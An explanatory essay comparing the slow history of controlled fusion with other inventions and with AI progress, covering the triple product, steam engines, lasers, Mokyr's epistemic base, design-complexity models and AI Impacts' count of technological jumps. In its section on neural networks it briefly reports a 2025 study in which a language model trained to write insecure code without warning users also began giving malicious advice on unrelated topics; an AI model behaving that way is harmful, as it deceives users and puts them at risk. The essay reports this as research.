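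The easiest fuel to use for fusion is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes the plasma, and a helium nucleus, which stays and heats it. If this heating matches the heat leaking out, the plasma keeps burning without external heating, a state physicists call ignition.

The requirement depends on the density of the nuclei, *n*, the temperature, *T*, and the confinement time, *τ*, which measures how long the plasma holds its heat. Nuclei react in pairs, so the heating rises with *n*². In the range that reactors aim for, it also rises roughly with *T*². The plasma loses heat at a rate proportional to *nT*/*τ*. Setting the heating at least equal to the loss gives a condition on the three quantities multiplied together, known as the triple product:

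*n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

Here *n* is the number of nuclei in a cubic metre, *τ* is in seconds, and *T* is in kiloelectronvolts (keV). One keV is nearly 12 million degrees. At 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for two seconds. If the fuel stayed together for only a tenth of a billionth of a second, it would have to be 20 billion times denser.

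The Sun meets its own version of this condition through gravity, which works only for something as heavy as a star. It therefore shows that fusion is possible, but not how engineers could confine the fuel. The Sun's fusion is also too slow to be worth copying, since a cubic metre of its core gives off less heat than the same volume of resting human bodies.

A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of a fission bomb to heat, crush and confine its fuel. The United States tested one in November 1952, after less than three years of development. For a reactor, most researchers turned to magnetic fields to confine the fuel, because plasma that touches a solid wall cools and damages the wall.

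### Why plasma escapes

Lyman Spitzer, a physicist at Princeton, began work on a magnetic reactor in 1951. He planned three machines of increasing size and expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. He hoped to have the third machine, in effect a prototype power plant, running within a decade. His first machine reached only half the temperature he expected, and the plasma escaped much faster than he had predicted.

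Spitzer had treated the particles in a plasma as independent of one another. The neutrons in a fission reactor are almost exactly independent because they hardly ever meet, which is one reason Fermi could calculate so well what his pile would do. But the charged particles in a plasma push and pull on each other all the time, so they move together in waves and eddies. The laws that govern each particle were old and well tested, but nobody could work out from them what trillions of particles would do together. Fusion researchers therefore lacked the kind of principle engineers need, one that would let them tell good reactor designs from bad ones.

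Fusion researchers made their best progress by trial and error. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that their tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that also run a current through the plasma, had reached 10 million degrees and held plasma for up to 20 thousandths of a second. Princeton's largest machine had reached one million degrees for one thousandth of a second. Nobody really knew why tokamaks worked better. Researchers built many more and fitted rules to the results. One rule was that doubling a tokamak's radius might quadruple the confinement time.

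Some advances were accidents. In 1982, for example, a German team discovered H-mode, a state in which plasma holds its heat much better. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that physicists in Lausanne have only now found a reliable way to predict how much heating it takes to reach it.

### Fusion at the end of 2026

The best results so far have come from lasers. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 beams at a target that holds a small capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than reached the target. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. The lasers draw roughly 300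 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot returned only about 3 per cent of the energy drawn. The facility had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025, whereas a laser power plant would need 5 to 20 shots every second.

Small details of the capsule can greatly affect the yield. Its carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which used to sit in a layer with sharp edges. The Russian-language *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports that when researchers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually instead, two shots gave up to 2.2 times the yield of the closest comparable shot with the old design.

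The largest magnetic fusion machine is ITER, a tokamak that an international partnership is building in southern France. Its designers want it to produce ten times the power used to heat the plasma. On 25 and 26 November 2026, workers lowered the seventh of nine core modules into place with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that they had installed the sixth in July, almost six months early, but the plan they are ahead of has been much delayed. When construction started in 2006, the partners expected to switch ITER on in 2016 at a cost of $5 billion. The official cost is now $22 billion. Research is now scheduled to start in 2034 and the use of deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора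 ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*.

Private companies hope to get there sooner. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which has raised $450 million, announced in April that it had licensed nearly 200 patents from the laboratory that runs the laser facility. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that the Canadian company General Fusion heated a plasma past 1 keV in October, but the temperature in the worked example above is 15 times higher. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that another company, Fuse, announced a record for private firms of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot. That corresponds to at most about 4 joules of fusion energy. The laser record is about two million times higher, so if Fuse does hold the private record, no company was close to getting more energy out than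 it put in.

### Is AGI at least as far off as fusion?

Zoellner (2021), in *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, argues that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. Zoellner reasons that scientists fully understand the laws behind fusion, agree that its blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. AGI has none of these advantages, according to Zoellner. Its largest projects cost tens of millions, and most experts think its existing blueprints would fail at any size. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 11 November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

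Several readers objected. One answered that funding depends on the opinions of politicians and the public, so it is weak evidence about a technology. This reader also denied that experts agreed tokamaks would ever produce practical energy, and thought ITER's cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on hardware. Another pointed out that experts tend to be too optimistic about fusion and too pessimistic about AI. Zoellner replied that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines ever since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. A third reader cited Hitler's plan for giant railways with rails 3 metres apart, which needed no dramatic new technology but were never built, whereas people did land on the Moon.

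One reader compared AGI to a bomb in reply, noting that people have been able to set off fusion for about 70 years and that only controlling it is hard. AGI might not need such control, because once it worked it would keep working. The reader also argued the other side, pointing out that fusion starts by itself all over the universe, whereas nobody has seen intelligence anywhere but on Earth.

Zoellner's premise about known laws is weaker than it looks. Physicists knew the laws that govern each particle in a plasma, but for decades they could not predict what the plasma would do. AI researchers know the rules of a neural network just as exactly, but they can't deduce from those rules what a larger network will be able to do. Both fields have instead relied on measured trends in how performance improves with size.

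The other premises are weaker now. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI, far more than ITER will cost in total. Experts no longer agree that existing AI designs would fail at any size, although Brooks and Byrnes still think they would. Zoellner's forecast about fusion has held up better. He gave less than even odds that fusion would reach "positive energy" by 2035, which was then ITER's target. The laser facility met one definition of that goal 13 months after his forecast, but ITER will now miss the 2035 date by about four years. Since neither AGI nor a commercial fusion plant exists yet, Zoellner could still be right about which comes first.

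### What separates the cases

The hydrogen bomb and the fusion reactor depend on the same kind of reaction, but the bomb took less than three years to develop and the reactor has taken more than seventy. The reactor is harder mainly because it has to produce more energy than it uses, again and again, without wearing out, whereas a bomb can waste most of its energy and has to work only once, destroying itself in the process. Some fission bombs have even looser requirements. The Americans were so sure of the design they used on Hiroshima that they never tested it.

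AI also has limited room for error, because an uncorrected mistake can ruin a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time does so 90 per cent of the time. But a program can check its work and go back, which is impossible with a plasma, so making AGI work at all seems closer in difficulty to building a bomb than to building a fusion reactor. An AGI that people could safely rely on might have to meet much stricter conditions.

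The time and money each trial takes also matter. Fermi's colleagues built their 16 test piles in about two months, while fusion researchers have often waited a decade or more for the next large machine. Turchi (2022), who works for a fusion company, points out that electric rocket engines improved through frequent, quick tests, and that useful fusion experiments may be too big and expensive for this. AI researchers can train small networks for a few dollars and use the results to plan larger ones. This difference is probably a better reason to expect AGI before fusion power than any that Zoellner's readers gave. The reason would be weaker if AGI depended on something that appears only in the largest and most expensive models.

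A lack of money explains some of fusion's delay, though nobody can say how much. In 1976 American researchers drew up several plans for a demonstration power plant, with completion dates ranging from 1990 to 2005. They also described a level of spending too low to ever produce one, and the United States has consistently spent less than that since the 1980s. Other countries kept paying, and the world was spending nearly $1.3 billion a year on fusion by the early 1980s, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. The bomb project had enough money within about three years to pursue several methods at once, and AI now has that kind of funding.

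AI has no agreed counterpart to *k*. One candidate is the number of equally large improvements that each improvement in AI makes possible when AI systems do the research. If that number were above 1, progress would sustain itself. Fermi could measure *k* in a small pile and calculate how much more uranium he needed, but AI researchers have no accepted way to do either. Szilard in 1933 and Spitzer in 1951 couldn't make that kind of calculation. Szilard lacked one fact, which element to use, and other people found it in five years. Spitzer lacked an understanding of plasma that physicists were still completing in 2026. If AGI requires something that AI researchers don't yet know, they can't tell whether the gap is more like Szilard's or Spitzer's.

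## How much theory helps invention

Trial and error has mattered even more in some inventions than in fusion research. Some machines worked long before anyone could properly explain them, while others were built only decades after a sound theory existed.

| Invention | What people knew first | What they still lacked | First working device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Air has pressure (1640s) | A machine that could use it | 1712 |
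| Laser | Light can make atoms emit more light (1917) | A way to keep enough atoms energised | 1960 |
| Field-effect transistor | An electric field might control a current (1920s) | Control over the semiconductor's surface | 1950s |
| Synthetic ammonia | How heat and pressure affect the yield (by 1908) | A cheap catalyst | 1909 in a laboratory, 1913 in a factory |

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

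Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his first successful steam engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense it. This left a partial vacuum, and the air outside pushed the piston down. Historians don't know how much science Newcomen had read, but his engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had established only in the previous century.

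Engineers improved the steam engine before anyone had a good theory of heat. In 1765, James Watt noticed that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam on reheating the cylinder after each spray of cold water. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel instead, which cut coal use by more than half. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, engineers published monthly reports on how much water each mine's engine pumped per bushel of coal. By copying whatever worked, they roughly tripled the average between 1811 and the 1840s.

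The French engineer Sadi Carnot supplied the central idea of the missing theory in 1824, and physicists developed it into thermodynamics around 1850. Carnot realised that even a perfect engine can turn only part of its heat into work. In modern terms, the largest possible share is 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ, where *T*ₕ is the temperature of the steam and *T*꜀ is that of the cooling water, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and water at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or 21 per cent. With steam at 200 °C, it is 38 per cent. Newcomen's engines had converted about 1 per cent at best. Engineers already knew from experience that hotter steam saved coal, but now they could calculate how much more they could improve their engines.

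Inventors still find things that work before theory can explain them. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, for example, and have not agreed on why they work.

### The long waits for the laser and the transistor

In 1917 Albert Einstein worked out that when an atom holds extra energy, a passing photon, or particle of light, can trigger it to emit a second, identical photon. Those two can trigger others, so the beam grows. But an atom without the extra energy absorbs the photon. At room temperature only about one atom in 10³⁰ has enough energy to emit the red light of a ruby laser, so a beam of that light normally shrinks. To build a laser, someone had to get more atoms into the high-energy state than remained in the low one.

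In 1954 Charles Townes's group used stimulated emission to amplify microwaves, whose photons carry much less energy than those of visible light. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 by surrounding a ruby rod with a flash lamp. According to AI Impacts, few of the researchers racing to build a laser had expected his design to work, and his rivals were pursuing more practical designs that were harder to get right. They doubted his design partly because a measurement had suggested that ruby turned only about 1 per cent of the light it absorbed into the red light the laser needed. Maiman repeated the measurement and got about 75 per cent. Like the Wright brothers, he used sound equations and corrected a wrong number that other people had put into them.

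The laser was easier to invent than the 43 years between Einstein's theory of stimulated emission and the first laser suggest. Physicists had most of the necessary quantum theory by the 1930s, but hardly anybody tried to build such a device until the 1950s.

The transistor was a harder problem. In the 1920s the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for patents on a device that would use an electric field to control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor. There is no good evidence that he made one work, and physicists had no proper theory of semiconductors until the 1930s. William Shockley of Bell Labs calculated in 1945 that a similar device should amplify a signal, but the effect was too small to detect.

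In 1946 his colleague John Bardeen used theory to explain why this reasonable idea kept failing. Electrons trapped at the surface of the semiconductor were shielding the inside from the field. While studying those surfaces, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made a different kind of transistor in December 1947. Working field-effect transistors followed in the 1950s. The version now used in nearly all chips dates from 1959, after another Bell Labs team had learned to reduce the trapping at the surface of silicon with a layer of oxide.

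### Thousands of tests for one catalyst

One molecule of nitrogen combines with three of hydrogen to make two of ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser. Chemists could work out the best conditions from thermodynamics. High pressure raises the yield because four molecules become two and take up less room. Heat lowers it because the reaction gives off heat. At 500 °C, the gas settles at about 0.1 per cent ammonia under ordinary pressure and about 17 per cent at 200 atmospheres. Cooler gas would yield more, but it reacts too slowly to be useful unless there is a very good catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up.

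In 1909, Fritz Haber produced a small, steady flow of ammonia using osmium as the catalyst, but the metal was too rare for industry to depend on. No theory could predict a better catalyst, so Alwin Mittasch's team at the chemical company BASF ran about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances by early 1912. They settled on iron with small amounts of other oxides, and Carl Bosch's factory opened in 1913. Chemists did not understand in detail how the iron catalyst worked until the 1970s and 1980s.

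Thermodynamics gave Haber and Bosch a reason to build expensive high-pressure equipment and keep looking for a catalyst, but they needed testing to find one. Testing alone would not have been enough either. Thousands of tests at ordinary pressure would have failed, because a catalyst makes a reaction faster but cannot raise the 0.1 per cent limit on yield.

An AI Impacts post distinguishes uncertain scientists from confused ones. The people who developed penicillin were uncertain. They disagreed about how stable it was and how well it would treat patients, but they agreed that the mould produced something that stopped bacteria from growing, and they mostly knew what they didn't know. The post suggests that major advances have come from uncertain communities and not from confused ones, though its author later conceded that flight might be a counterexample. The author also gave about a 50 per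 cent chance that at least one of the post's general claims was mostly wrong. By this standard AI researchers look somewhat confused, since they disagree about whether current systems lack anything fundamental.

### Mokyr's epistemic base

The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains in general terms how inventors manage without understanding why their inventions work, and how this limits them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded him half of that year's economics Nobel for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires.

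According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making something work, and propositional knowledge concerns the regularities in nature that explain why it works. The propositional knowledge behind a technique is its epistemic base. When the base is very narrow, people know only that the technique works. Mokyr would count a sailor's record of the trade winds as propositional knowledge, so the base need not be a theory in the modern sense.

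Mokyr argues that people can invent things while knowing little about why they work, but soon have trouble improving them. Econlib gives the example of James Hargreaves, who made the spinning jenny by tinkering with machinery and needed no scientific principle. People who don't know why a method works can't easily tell which changes would improve it or what other problems it might solve. Mokyr's evidence is largely historical. Earlier societies produced impressive inventions but did not keep refining them, whereas refinements continued after the Industrial Revolution.

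Food canning was invented before anyone understood why it worked, and theory later helped improve it. Nicolas Appert published his method of sealing food in jars and boiling them in 1810, half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause decay. Canners had to guess how long to boil each food, and some cans spoiled. In the 1890s two researchers in Massachusetts identified the heat-resistant bacteria responsible, and canners could then set times and temperatures on a scientific basis.

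Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas* supports Mokyr but describes a serious objection from historians of science. They argue that science as we know it dates from the nineteenth century, so it cannot have caused an Industrial Revolution that began earlier. They credit tinkerers with the key technologies, starting with the steam engine.

The steam engine supports each side in part. Newcomen relied on the discovery of air pressure, which Mokyr can fairly count as propositional knowledge. But the Cornish engineers tripled the efficiency of their engines before thermodynamics existed, so improvement on a narrow epistemic base continued there for several decades. They had an accurate measure of success and a way to share results. Mokyr's claim that narrow bases lead to stagnation is also hard to test, because nobody can measure how wide a base is, and anyone who calls a base narrow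 only after progress has stopped will always find the claim confirmed.

### When science helps most

In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) studied a large sample of inventions instead of selected histories. They treated an invention as a new combination of components and asked when scientific knowledge helps people find good combinations. They found that this depends on coupling, which is how much changing one component affects how the others work. Silicon is an extreme case. An impurity of 10 parts in a billion can change its electrical resistance more than 10,000-fold, according to *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, a guide to the same research for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review.

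Fleming and Sorenson studied about 17,000 patents that the United States granted in May and June 1990. They counted an inventor as having drawn on science if the patent cited scientific work, and they measured the patent's usefulness by how many later patents cited it. To estimate coupling, they used the patent office's detailed categories as stand-ins for components. If 100 earlier patents used a component and between them combined it with 80 other kinds, it is probably easy to combine, whereas if they combined it with only 10, it is probably hard to combine. A patent made up mostly of hard-to-combine components counts as highly coupled.

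One study found that science helped most when the components were highly coupled. Science can help inventors find good combinations more directly, avoid hopeless ones, and persist after failures. For example, David Wong of the drug company Eli Lilly had a theory of how brain cells absorb serotonin, so he kept working on a group of compounds that had shown no promise and eventually found Prozac.

Inkjet printing is an example of strong coupling between the parts of a design. Lord Kelvin published the basic idea in 1867. IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions of dollars on printers that were fragile and unreliable because the chemistry of the ink, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected one another. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied the physics of how superheated liquids form bubbles.

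MIT Sloan Management Review reports that inventions from science-guided work on coupled components had, on average, twice the impact of inventions that recombined independent components. But the two groups differed in the kind of component as well as the method, so science may explain only part of the difference in impact.

A more general difficulty is that laboratories with more money, for example, may both read more science and make better inventions. Leiden Madtrics' *Tracing science-technology-linkages through patent in-text references* found that patents citing more scientific articles receive more citations, even when compared only with patents of the same year and technical class. That comparison removes some differences between fields but not those between laboratories.

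Clancy observes in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain* that only a minority of new technologies rely directly on science. But the share of patents that cite scientific articles grew from 6 per cent in 1980 to 30 per cent in 2015.

Inventors who can't work out how components interact can still try many combinations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, this works if new variations are cheap and there is an accurate test for each one. Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 versions of the light bulb, which were cheap to make and easy to test by seeing how long each stayed lit. Drug companies can also screen compounds cheaply, but their tests on cells are a poor guide to what happens in patients, so they often learn that a drug doesn't work only after an expensive clinical trial.

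The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how valuable theory is when trials are expensive. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that the delay on an undersea cable grows with the square of its length, so a cable twice as long would be four times as slow. Wildman Whitehouse, the company's electrician, rejected this and applied very high voltages to the finished cable. It failed in 1858 after three weeks. Each trial used up a whole cable, and there was no lasting transatlantic cable until 1866.

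### A model of design complexity

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned the idea of interacting parts into a mathematical model. A product in this model has *n* components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects *d* components in total, including itself. An inventor then improves the product by blind trial and error:

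1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect.
3. Give every one of them a new cost at random.
4. Keep the changes if the total cost of those components falls, and otherwise undo them.

Interactions between components slow progress because several components have to turn out well together. In a simple example, every component costs 0.1, and an attempt to improve one gives it a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the components are independent, one attempt in 10 lowers the cost. If each change affects two components, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens one time in 50. The odds of lowering the total cost are about one in 220 with three components and about one in 940 with four.

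After many attempts, the total cost *c* follows a simple rule:

*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*\*))

Here *t* is the number of attempts, and *γ* (gamma) measures how rare good versions of a single component are. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely, and it is higher when cheap versions are harder to find. The design complexity, *d*\*, is the same as *d* if every component affects equally many others. Setting *γ* to 1 and the starting cost to 100 gives these results for two designs:

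| Increase in attempts | Cost when *d*\* = 1 | Cost when *d*\* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 8 times | 12.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001 | 1 |

Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts for the first design and eight times as many for the second. With a design complexity of 10, it would take 1,024 times as many. The middle case, where *γd*\* is 3, is the most realistic because each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, which is typical of manufactured products if cumulative production is used as a proxy for attempts.

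The number of components, *n*, does not appear in the exponent, so a product with a million independent parts eventually improves along the same kind of curve as a product with ten. Even if intelligence is a mass of details, as Hanson thinks it may be, the details could therefore be fairly easy to master as long as people can work on them separately.

In real designs, some components are harder to improve than others. A component may improve when an inventor changes it directly, or when a change to another component affects it. McNerney and colleagues take the easiest of these routes for each component, then set *d*\* by the component whose easiest route is hardest, which is a bottleneck. If a design has several equally bad bottlenecks, its cost falls fairly smoothly, but if it has only one, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply when a rare attempt succeeds. Sudden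 progress can therefore come from luck with a single bottleneck as well as from a sudden insight.

The model assumes an unrealistically ignorant inventor. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and experience with earlier designs, and they suggest reducing the connections between components. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) points out that models of this kind also cannot explain why people who repeatedly attempt something split into two groups whose results grow further apart.

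### Do simpler designs improve faster?

In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. In the 100 most-cited patents for each technology, they counted six words that tend to appear when one part causes trouble for another: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". These words were most common in aircraft patents and least common in CT scanner patents.

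Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. It stayed positive in all 20 random subsets of 14 technologies. The word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in the rate of improvement. But words like "fail" and "overcome" may also be common in patents for old technologies whose easy improvements have already been made, which would produce the same pattern for a different reason.

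Basnet and Magee describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's physical explanation for why the parts of some designs interact so much. Machines that handle a lot of power, such as jet engines, have powerful side effects, and designers who need to save weight make one part do several jobs. Computer chips process information at very low power, so their designers can keep the parts from disturbing one another. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated how fast 1,757 kinds of technology improve and found that most of the fastest-improving were software. They inferred these rates from how patents cite one another rather than measuring each technology's performance.

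These results concern how technologies improve once they work, which can be very different from how hard it is to build the first working version. Physicists built a nuclear reactor within four years of discovering fission, but *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows that the cost of American nuclear electricity later doubled or tripled. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, 115 years after Edmond Becquerel discovered that light can produce a current. The price of solar modules then fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013.

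We can't use studies of patents and costs to predict when AGI will arrive. Patent records leave out most of the projects that never produced anything. The design-complexity model assumes that the inventor starts with a working product, and nobody can count the interactions in a design that doesn't exist yet. The studies are more useful for judging which parts of AI research can progress without theory.

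### Cheap trials and tangled networks

Neural networks meet both conditions for successful trial and error. Small ones are cheap to train, and researchers can measure how well each one predicts text it wasn't trained on, much as the Wrights tested small wings in their wind tunnel.

Training is also far more efficient than the blind search in McNerney's model. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and each needs to become slightly stronger or slightly weaker. Guessing every direction at random would get them all right once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, or about 10³⁰¹. Calculus gives all 1,000 directions at once, with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Because the connections interact strongly, training changes them only a little at each step, but nobody has to understand the interactions. This helps explain Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods tend to beat human insight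 as computers get cheaper.

In a trained neural network, one connection may contribute to thousands of abilities, and most abilities depend on many connections. Engineers therefore can't take out a faulty part and replace it, and further training to change one behaviour may change others. In 2025, for example, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

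Fleming and Sorenson's result suggests that theory should be especially valuable for this kind of problem. Developers can do without it when they can test for the behaviour they want. Testing is harder when faults appear only in rare situations or when results take months to judge. A model that passes a short test may still do badly in a real job, much as a drug that works on cells may fail in patients. If AGI mostly requires skills that computers can check quickly, developers may reach it with little more understanding than they have now. If it requires good judgement over long projects, each trial will take longer, and a theory would let developers skip more of them.

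A theory could also show whether developers are improving the wrong kind of system. In the 1980s the Lord Corporation was trying to make shock absorbers from fluids that thicken in an electric field. Its engineer Dave Carlson calculated that such fluids would be impractical even at their best, and the company switched to magnetic ones, which worked. Byrnes and Brooks believe that language models have a similar limit, but nobody has a calculation like Carlson's for AI. Small experiments can't settle the matter, because they compare versions of a network but don't show how good the best possible version would be.

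## How often technologies make sudden jumps

The history of the atomic bomb alone can't show whether its sudden arrival was typical. Answering that requires counting how often progress jumped across many technologies. AI Impacts began such a count to learn whether AI was likely to leap ahead on the way to human-level ability. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

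### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 points a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-point gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the invention came 95 years early.

Superconductors, which carry electricity with no resistance, improved suddenly in 1987. They work only when very cold, and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. That year, physicists found that a compound called YBCO beat the record by nearly 60 degrees, which AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

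When progress compounds, the researchers extrapolate a steady percentage growth rate instead, so a jump in a fast-moving field must be very large to count. If a measure doubles every year, a jump of ten years' progress is a thousandfold improvement. From 2012 to 2018, the computation used in the largest AI training runs doubled about every 3.4 months. A company that used 10,000 times as much as the trend predicted would have been less than four years ahead of it. An AI advance could therefore matter enormously without reaching ten years' progress, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted.

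The group called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace also judged which jumps were clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend, and called those robust.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one measure. Grace discusses the likely causes of each, and these causes fall roughly into four groups.

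| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Will to spend |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Will to spend |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Threshold on another measure |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | Threshold on another measure |
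| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Will to spend |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Threshold on another measure |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold on another measure |
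| YBCO, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | New physics |

Money and determination explain three of these jumps better than any discovery does. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, Brunel built it because he thought it would be good. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13 before the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt reached 62.5 metres.

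The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, mainly to frighten people. It accepted poor accuracy and a small payload to get that range. The shells rose about 25 miles. Grace puts the previous altitude record at around 1 mile, but the study's own table lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres, or 4.5 miles, in 1803. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier if anyone had wanted one.

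In four other cases, a technology had to cross a threshold on one measure before its progress on another counted. For example, the Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the fastest ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for 16 years before one had the range to cross without stopping, and that one was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

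Simple physics made a large jump in speed unavoidable when ballistic missiles became able to cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight. On a flat Earth with no air, a missile launched at 45 degrees would travel a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, roughly the shortest Atlantic crossing, it would have to launch at about 5 kilometres per second, which gives it a speed over the ground of about 6,900 knots. The Lockheed Constellation that set the record in 1945 flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes were.

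Telegraphs already worked on land, so the difficulty with the first transatlantic cable was laying and running one that was long enough. It took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that speed, a 1,400-word message would have taken more than nine days, and a ship could have carried it just as quickly. The cable was therefore an advance only for shorter messages, where the jump was equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

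The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span. A new theory of bridge design let its engineers make it unusually thin for its length, without the standard stiffening trusses. It also connected New York with New Jersey, where an expensive bridge was exceptionally worthwhile.

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBCO depended on new physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Physicists explained superconductivity in 1957 and took their theory to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. Others tried similar materials, and within two years the record was about 125 kelvin.

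The idea that one last insight makes everything else possible fits YBCO best, though the insight there was only that an unlikely kind of material worked. The bomb fits only partly, because most of the labour came after the physics. The bridge fits less well, because the new theory improved one kind of structure and led to little else. At most three of the ten events therefore support the idea.

### Faster progress after a jump

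Grace noticed that a jump often marks the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 measures had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. After the discovery of YBCO, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and the rate increased to 164 around the time of the first jet-powered cars.

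Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check, and part of it may be arithmetic. Suppose progress speeds up from 1 point a year to 10, and the next record comes two years later. The record will have risen by 20 points, which would have taken 20 years at the old rate, so it counts as an 18-year jump even though progress was steady over those two years. Either way, if an AI system arrives far ahead of the trend, people should be prepared for the next ones to come quickly too.

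### Famous inventions that were not jumps

Penicillin transformed medicine, but AI Impacts found that American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated, never dropped suddenly by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. They already had a drug known as the "magic bullet", and penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective, though it was far less unpleasant to take.

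Progress was also smooth on the study's two measures of AI. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend. However, the contest had been running for just two years, so there was little trend to compare it with. Computer chess improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of schedule stood out to Grace. Chess programs overtook the human world champion during that period, so machines can pass the best human at a task without a jump in ability.

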